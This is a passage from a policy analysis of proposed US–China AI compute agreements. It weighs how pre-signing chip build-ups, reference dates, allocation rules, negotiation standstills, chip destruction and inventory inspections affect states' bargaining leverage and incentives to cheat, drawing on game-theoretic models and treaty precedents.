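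The plan also doesn't say how governments should settle lesser disputes. They would ban practices that most nations considered unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout", a phrase that *Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes and criticizes. Compute that a rival could not destroy would presumably add to a country's clout, giving it another reason to have more compute when it signs. Kokotajlo replied that even such a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose a better arrangement.

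Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up. Its share of working compute would rise from 8 to 20 percent, and it could use everyone's published algorithms. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed anything, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has today. If the destruction went ahead, China would return to its old disadvantage in chips but keep what it had learned about algorithms and probably chipmaking. Davidson considers this far from decisive, because he thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI taking over by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

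Others doubt that China would sign at all. Mowshowitz reports one commentator's view that China might accept equality with the United States but not a deal that made American superiority permanent. Alexander, by contrast, describes the plan as an enforced tie that would favor China. Both descriptions are partly right, because China would be much closer to equality while the deal lasted but would face a tenfold disadvantage if the deal ended. China would therefore have more reason to contest the reserve than any other part of Plan A, and it could improve its share by acquiring chips before the talks.

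*Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China will fall behind. In reply, Kokotajlo concedes that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but thinks the United States would then have more. If he is right, a successful Chinese build-up could get China better terms even under an agreement with no reserve.

Davidson's tentative alternative is to stop building chips and chip factories first, and let AI improve slowly through better software. This would keep chips from piling up, though he admits that software is easier to steal and that progress through more compute is probably safer. Halting construction would also make chips bought before signing more valuable, because newer chips would not reduce their value and the split of 80, 8 and 12 percent would apply during the deal as well as after a breakdown. The missile freeze of 1972 similarly preserved the lead in land-based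 launchers that the Soviet Union had built up during the talks.

### A cap on training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have taken, and allow somewhat smaller ones under supervision. Countries would have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it. At typical efficiency, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the cap.

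Every country gets the same cap on the size of training runs, so buying chips before signing does not entitle a country to train larger models. Extra chips would also hardly help it use its allowance, because the chips that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025 could in principle complete the largest permitted run in under an hour. A country could still make money by using more chips to run existing models, but it would have that reason to buy them even without an agreement.

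The leverage comes from being able to leave the agreement. Chips in a declared facility remain in their owner's hands, and a country that expelled the inspectors could use them to start a much larger training run. The draft allows for stricter limits on chipmaking equipment to guard against a party building up capacity inside the agreement and then leaving. Such limits would restrain a build-up after signing, but countries that expect them could rush to buy equipment beforehand, as buyers did in December 2023 because of Dutch export limits. Equipment is also better to hoard than chips, because a factory can use it for years to make newer designs.

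### Gan's agreement clock

More compute can also make an agreement harder to sustain, whatever the agreement promises the compute's owner, because it shortens the time needed to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas and the rest from its own research. If the follower secretly broke the pause, closing the gap would take 12 months because it would have less to copy as it got closer.

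Compute doubles every six months during the pause. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so that speed doubles every year. After two years, this cuts the catch-up time to 5.74 months, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

The leader needs to discover the program within that time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race openly, and 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and the other does not respond in time. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts its own program and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from keeping the agreement.

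A shorter catch-up time means inspectors must work harder to have that 32 percent chance. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, 1.5 covers enough monitoring only if inspectors have at least 6.89 months. Catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost |
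|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

By month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.00, than pay for the inspections.

Gan does not consider what happens if a country builds up before signing, but the effect can be inferred from the model, in which growth in the follower's compute shortens the catch-up time. If the follower doubled its compute before signing and the capability gap stayed the same, the agreement would start with a catch-up time of 10.25 months, a level it would otherwise reach after six months. It would then be worth paying for until month 12.9 instead of month 18.9. A roughly ninefold build-up would make it unsupportable from the first day. This is a numerical version of Volpe's threat–assurance trade-off,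 since the compute that gives the follower leverage also makes its promise more expensive to check.

The agreement is more fragile when the follower depends less on the leader's ideas. In one variant, the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Both its compute and its reliance on its own research contribute to the difference. To separate the two effects, the table applies an equation from Gan's appendix to followers that copy nothing and differ only in compute.

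| Follower's compute relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at signing | How long the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11.3 months | 11 months |
| One fifth | 8.7 months | 5 months |
| One quarter | 8.0 months | 3 months |
| One half | 6.0 months | never |
| Equal | 4.4 months | never |

In the Plan A example, China goes from a tenth to a fifth by doubling its holdings, which would cut the agreement's life by more than half. Going from a quarter to a half would prevent the agreement from starting.

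These results depend heavily on what counts as a successful breakout. Gan assumes that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking a leader that is still paused. But in the main example, the leader restarts when the 36-month pause ends and still reaches the final level of AI first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating, and its build-up would threaten the agreement much less.

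Gan's payoffs and monitoring cost are also illustrative. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could be sustained until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. The main example also assumes that each country would have an even share of control after an open race. If the follower could expect 55 percent, it would have less to gain by cheating, and the agreement would last until month 25.7. A build-up might well raise the follower's share. With both doubled compute and a 55 percent share, the agreement would last until about month 19.7, slightly longer than with no build-up. Gan does not link the two effects, so the model doesn't show which would be stronger.

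A build-up by the leader looks harmless in the main example only because Gan assumes that growing compute makes cheating easier for the follower, while the time available to catch a cheating leader stays fixed at 12 months. When Gan lets that time shrink too, and treats a year's worth of full-speed progress as decisive, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4. More American compute at signing would presumably shorten the agreement further, because China would have less time to respond.

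The threat to restart may not be believable either. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which a full-speed race would very likely end in catastrophe. With those risks in the game, a leader that caught a cheater at the start of the pause would rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research eventually makes restarting less dangerous, but the agreement can then be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Davidson found the same difficulty in Plan A, where a government would have to destroy much of its own economy to punish a cheater.

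Finally, catch-up time shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would hold it at its level on the day of signing. If a follower had a quarter of the leader's compute, inspectors would have eight months' warning for as long as the freeze held. On Gan's numbers, that is enough for a lasting agreement. If the follower had doubled its compute to half the leader's before signing, inspectors would have six months, which is too little for any agreement.

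## Rules that could weaken the incentive

Negotiators can partly control how much compute a follower has when the agreement is signed, because they choose which chips count, how to divide the limit and what happens to the surplus. Each choice blocks one way of turning capacity into leverage but leaves others open.

### A reference date in the past

Suppose two parties hold 100 and 20 units of compute. They agree to share 100 permits in proportion to their stocks, and each permit lets its owner keep one unit.

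| Before the count | Larger party's permits | Smaller party's permits | Units bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Smaller party adds 20 | 71.4 | 28.6 | 20 |
| Larger party adds 20 | 85.7 | 14.3 | 20 |
| Both double | 83.3 | 16.7 | 120 |

Adding 20 units gains the smaller party 11.9 permits but would gain the larger party only 2.4. If a permit is worth 2 and an extra unit costs 1, the smaller party spends 20 to gain permits worth 23.8. The larger party would have to add 100 units to win those permits back, which would be worthwhile only if a permit were worth more than 8.4. Both parties would then have paid for extra units and ended up with the original division of permits.

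If the parties measure their stocks on a date that has already passed, the gain from adding 20 units is zero. The best evidence for this rule is that Alaska's halibut boats could gain no quota by rushing, while Chinese refrigerant makers, whose baseline years were still ahead, did rush. The date doesn't have to be certain. In the example, adding 20 units becomes a losing bet once the date has more than a 16 percent chance of surviving the talks, and above about 28 percent even one extra unit is not worth buying. (This assumes the units have no other use. Companies would still buy chips that pay for themselves.)

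A party can defeat the rule by reopening the cutoff date, as Japan did for one battleship in 1921, or by asking for exceptions for chips it had ordered but not received. Each side will also prefer the date on which its share was highest. The American share of the world's compute has been growing and the Chinese share shrinking, so China would probably want an earlier one.

An earlier baseline date would rely on worse records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 64,000 and 419,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 alone. Averaging capacity over several past quarters would reduce the effect of any single bad figure. It would also limit the gain from a late buildup if the baseline date were postponed. If the smaller party added its 20 units in the last of four quarters, its average would rise only from 20 to 25, and it would gain 3.3 permits instead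 of 11.9.

The main objection to basing limits on what each party held at an earlier date is that it would make the inequality of that date permanent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects critics of a chip agreement to complain, as critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do, that it unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. The baseline can also become outdated quickly. If the number of AI chips doubles every nine months, the rate Chip Briefing cites, the world will have about six times as many after two years of talks. Negotiators should therefore use the date only to set each party's share and decide the total later.

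### Dividing by something other than stock

If the limits depend on something other than chips, a party cannot raise its limit by buying chips. The table shows how 100 permits would be split if the United States were the larger party, China the smaller, and no one else took part. The population and economic figures are rough.

| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, in the example | 83 | 17 |
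| Equal limits | 50 | 50 |
| Population | 20 | 80 |
| Size of economy, at market exchange rates | 60 | 40 |
| Size of economy, adjusted for local prices | 43 | 57 |
| Half by stock, half equally | 67 | 33 |

China gains from every alternative to a stock-based rule, and if more countries took part, India would gain most from a population rule. The United States would object to all of these alternatives. Under equal limits, it would have to give up half its compute, while China could more than double its own. The two economic rules use different but respectable statistics, and choosing between them shifts 17 permits, so a party can also manipulate a formula without buying anything.

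Agreeing on how to divide capacity is harder than calculating the division. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman's critique of Plan A, argues that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment, while Washington would reject one that let China catch up. Inspections cannot fix this, because they show only whether a party is keeping to a division, not whether the division is acceptable.

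The parties could instead negotiate a ratio directly, without a formula, but they would still have an incentive to build up first, because in the surplus model each side's share depends on what both would have if talks failed. A party with more chips could hold out for a better ratio. Negotiating a ratio would also lead to the arguments over need that Hughes wanted to avoid in 1921.

A blended rule is probably the most promising. If the parties divided half the permits by stock and half equally, adding 20 units would bring the smaller party 6 permits instead of 11.9. At the prices above, those permits would be worth about 12, but the build-up would cost 20, so the party would no longer gain from it, even without a reference date.

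Some critics doubt that AI has anything suitable to divide. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and that a compliant research program looks the same as one that breaks the rules. This objection is stronger against limits on models than against limits on chips, which inspectors can count and convert into H100-equivalents. But two parties with the same number of chips can have very different software, and a deal that divided only the chips would leave any software advantage unrestricted, as the 1972 missile freeze did with MIRVs.

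### A standstill while talks continue

Iran's 2013 freeze is the best evidence that a standstill can work, though it came with daily inspections and sanctions relief.

Trade negotiators once tried a standstill aimed directly at build-ups for leverage. In September 1986, governments opened a new round of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed most world trade. In GATT's *Punta del Este Declaration*, they promised that until the talks ended they would add no barriers that broke the treaty and would not take trade measures "in such a manner as to improve" their negotiating positions. Any participant could report a measure, its own or someone else's, to an open surveillance body, according to *Surveillance Body Set Up on Standstill and Rollback* (1987), from the trade news service SUNS.

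By the end of October 1988, eleven participants had reported violations by seven others in 23 notifications (SUNS 1988). International organizations found that protectionist measures were still spreading. Part of the reason may be that the promise did not cover many "grey area" measures, which were perhaps not illegal but had no basis in the treaty, a gap SUNS (1986) had pointed out at the start. The governments did even worse on their promise to remove existing illegal barriers. In *Rollback Commitment Has Been a Failure*, Raghavan (1988) quotes GATT's own spokesman admitting this, since no government had reported removing any.

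A compute standstill should ban all additions, whatever their purpose, because nobody can prove that a company bought chips to improve its government's bargaining position. It should also cover compute rented abroad and stockpiles of memory and chipmaking tools, since a party could turn to these if the standstill counted only chips installed at home.

Negotiators would have to decide when a chip starts to count toward the limit. If only installed chips count, buyers will stockpile uninstalled ones. If chips count on delivery, buyers will place orders and take delivery the day the standstill ends. Counting orders is worse, because a company can inflate its total by signing a large order the week before talks and canceling it later. A workable rule might count delivered chips and hold ordered ones at the factory. Builders could then finish half-built data centers but not put new chips in them.

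Chip factories are a good place to enforce such rules. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could even halt production, because so few companies make the most advanced processors, memory and lithography machines. China's chip factories would need inspectors too. Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would make their own demands, such as security guarantees or a share of the profits.

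A long standstill creates a new danger, because both sides would suddenly receive the withheld chips if the talks failed. If factories kept working and the stock would otherwise double every nine months, the withheld chips would equal 59 percent of the existing stock after six months and 152 percent after a year. In Fearon's model, sudden shifts of this kind are what make war possible.

Software would also keep improving during a standstill. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, after a one-year standstill, each party could do with the same chips what would have taken three times as many a year earlier.

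Both problems are reasons for a standstill of about six months that lapses unless both sides renew it. A fixed end date also limits what a party can gain by stretching out the talks. China would gain the most from delay, because American companies are adding more chips. It would also have the most to lose when the standstill ended, because those companies have far more chips on order. That gives China a reason to settle before the deadline, though it might tempt Washington to wait for it.

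American companies would object to losing months of revenue, and the American government has already rejected a unilateral pause. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. A mutual pause would answer Bessent's objection, but only if each side could see that the other had stopped.

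### Making surplus chips useless

A government has less reason to buy extra chips if it expects to lose the use of them. The parties could seal the surplus in storage, move it abroad, destroy it, or let its owners keep it but limit how they use it.

Sealed storage is the least expensive option and the easiest to reverse. North Korea reprocessed its sealed fuel rods soon after it expelled the inspectors. Sealed chips would at least go out of date as long as factories kept making newer ones, which is why *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the best chips as hard to stockpile.

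The effect of moving chips abroad lasts longer, as it did when Iran shipped uranium to Russia. Scher and colleagues mention much the same options as Plan A: data centers in third countries and a way for each side to shut down the other's chips. Friedman warns that these exposed sites could make a crisis more dangerous, because a government that feared losing them might respond to a false alarm by acting first. The third countries might also refuse to host the data centers.

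Destroying chips is the most reliable option. The draft treaty counts even a broken chip as working until inspectors have watched its destruction and issued a certificate, because an owner could otherwise report chips as scrap and repair them later. The treaty would also let its governing council cap yearly chip production, so that no party could stockpile inside the agreement. A party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and first hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that they found little precedent for these exit terms, and that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

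Owners would want compensation for destroyed chips, and in the United States the Constitution might require it. But if a government buys back surplus chips at full price, a company can build up before the talks at no risk, which can defeat the measure. The parties could avoid this by paying full price only for chips bought before the reference date and scrap value for the rest, although American courts might not allow the lower payment.

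Companies can accept limits on use more easily because they can keep earning money from their chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe one method in detail. Technicians would link chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers but not the much larger flows of data that a big training run needs. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

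A limit set as a percentage of compute still rewards a build-up. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo has suggested requiring companies to use, for example, 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research and development. Under that rule, a company that goes from 20 units of compute to 40 doubles its research allowance from 4 to 8. A fixed allowance of 4 units would give it no reason to add the other 20, at least for research.

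Under any limit on use, chips would keep some value for a party that plans to leave the agreement, because it could reconnect the groups of chips once the inspectors had gone. Limits on use therefore work best against parties that want better terms inside an agreement, while removing or destroying chips also weakens a threat to walk out.

### Payments and deadlines

The larger party could also pay the smaller one not to build, as in Spaniel's model. In the permit example, the smaller party would gain a net 3.8 by adding 20 units, and the larger party would lose 23.8. Any payment between those amounts would leave both better off, because the smaller party would not spend 20 on unneeded chips.

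The concession should end if the buildup starts, so rented computing time is a good fit. An American company could rent Chinese customers time on chips in Malaysia, and Washington could end the arrangement within days, whereas it could not recover chips delivered to China. Chinese companies would get some of the computing power they want without adding to China's stock of chips. But Washington's rule of November 2026 restricts this kind of rental, and Congress would probably object too, since the House of Representatives had already voted overwhelmingly for a similar restriction.

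A party could exploit the payment by taking it while hiding chips, or by threatening to build something it never intended to build. It could also demand more later, as Robert Gates complained North Korea did. Paying in installments limits the loss if a party is hiding chips, but it encourages repeated demands because a party can ask for more at each renewal.

Short talks help in a different way, by leaving less time for a buildup. Two months' notice would be too little to build a data center but plenty to buy existing chips and memory, as Chinese buyers did in December 2024. A deadline for talks therefore also needs a past reference date or a standstill.

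Deadlines are also easy to ignore. The 60 days that Iran and the United States set themselves in 2026 ran out without a deal, and the trade round that began in 1986 finished three years late. A deadline puts pressure on the parties only if missing it has consequences, such as the release of the held chips or an end to payments. Even then, a party that expects to do well without a deal can wait.

Developing the monitoring equipment for an AI agreement would probably take far longer than the talks should last. Engineers could do most of that work before the talks, but that would warn companies that a limit was coming. The parties would do better to settle the reference date and the standstill quickly and leave the technical details for later.

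### Checking the starting inventory

Every measure except a fixed limit on use depends on knowing what each party had at the start. Scher and Thiergart recommend finding the chips once and then monitoring them with cameras or devices that report a chip's location. They would track chips rather than search for secret data centers because the supply chain is narrow and many small sites can work together on one training run.

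The draft treaty would require each party to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, including locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and to update the list every 90 days. Inspectors would start with the largest sites. The table combines Scher and colleagues' timetable with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of how visible clusters of each size are.

| Inspectors reach it by | Cluster size in H100-equivalents | What gives it away |
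|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 | Cooling towers and 10 megawatts of demand |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| Day 100 | Over 100 | Very little, since 100 fit in a 12-meter container |
| Year 2 | Over 16 | Mostly sales records and informants |

Most chips are in large clusters, so inspectors would account for most of the total within days. One computer program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. To find smaller sites, inspectors would rely on manufacturers' sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and payments to owners who come forward. But inspecting large sites first would give a government time to break up a cluster and hide the pieces, which the draft forbids but may not prevent.

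Sales records already cover most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a named company. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government actively concealed the site.

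A past reference date also requires inspectors to work out what a party owned months or years earlier. Serial numbers would help by identifying chips made after the date, which the party could not have owned then. They would not show whether the party bought an older chip secondhand after the date, so inspectors would also need resale records.

Different rules encourage different lies. When permits are allocated in proportion to stock, a party gains by overstating its stock. If the smaller party in the example claimed 30 units instead of 20, it would get 23.1 permits instead of 16.7 and could buy the missing chips later. To support the false count, it might borrow chips for inspection day, count the same chips at two sites, or present broken chips as working ones. Inspectors can catch most of this by checking serial numbers and testing a random sample.

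Equal percentage cuts encourage hiding instead. Suppose each party has to destroy half of what it declares, in front of inspectors. If the larger party has 100 units, it should end up with 50, but if it hides 20 and declares 80, it destroys 40 and keeps 60. Hiding is much harder to catch, because inspectors have to find the missing units rather than check units in front of them.

A penalty could make up for inspectors missing some hidden units. If they confiscate each hidden unit they find and also take a declared one, hiding a unit stops being worthwhile once they have a 25 percent chance of finding it. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the share of chip smuggling that is detected is also 25 percent, but its range runs from 10 to 80 percent. At 10 percent, inspectors would have to take four declared units for each hidden one they found.

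Stock-based permits make hiding chips less attractive, because a party loses part of a permit for each chip it doesn't declare. If the smaller party hid 5 of its 20 units, it would lose 3.6 permits. It would still have slightly more compute than if it had declared everything, but 5 of its units would be illegal and difficult to use. The rule that encourages parties to build before the count therefore also encourages them to declare what they have. Basing permits on stocks at a past date would largely preserve the incentive to declare chips held at that date, but would give parties no reason to declare chips they bought later.

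Friedman objects that the parties would have to trust each other's opening declarations whatever the technology, and that each would suspect the other of using inspections to spy. Governments could reduce their reliance on trust by comparing the declarations with their own intelligence. The suspicion of spying would remain, because a register of every large cluster could also be used to choose targets.

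### A package for two unequal parties

Two parties with 100 and 20 units could combine these measures. Both announce that only their average stock over the four quarters before the talks will count. They divide half of the 100 permits in proportion to that average and half equally, which gives them 66.7 and 33.3. They halt deliveries for six months while they negotiate the details, and the smaller party rents computing time from the larger one during the standstill. Inspectors then count the chips, starting with the largest sites, and confiscate four declared units for each hidden one they find.

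The larger party destroys 33.3 units, oldest first, and the smaller party may add 13.3. The same fixed limit on training applies to whatever each party keeps. Owners receive no permits for chips bought after the reference date, and only scrap value for any of those chips they must give up.

The larger party's lead would fall from five-to-one to two-to-one. The larger party would have to believe this was better than a race, and the smaller party would have to accept remaining behind. Both would still get some leverage from new chips, which would be useful if the talks failed. The standstill would limit that leverage only after talks began.

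The reference date is the weakest part of the package. An American fishery council can announce a control date because it has authority over the boats. Nobody has that authority over the United States and China, so they have to agree on the date, and whichever country has built more since the proposed date has a reason to reject it and more leverage to do so.

The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on the cutoff date years before they are ready to agree on anything else. A joint statement of the date would require no inspectors and would not restrict chip sales. If they could not agree even on that, one government could declare that it would never grant permits for chips the other acquired after a certain day. The other would then have to judge whether the first would really give up a deal rather than grant them.
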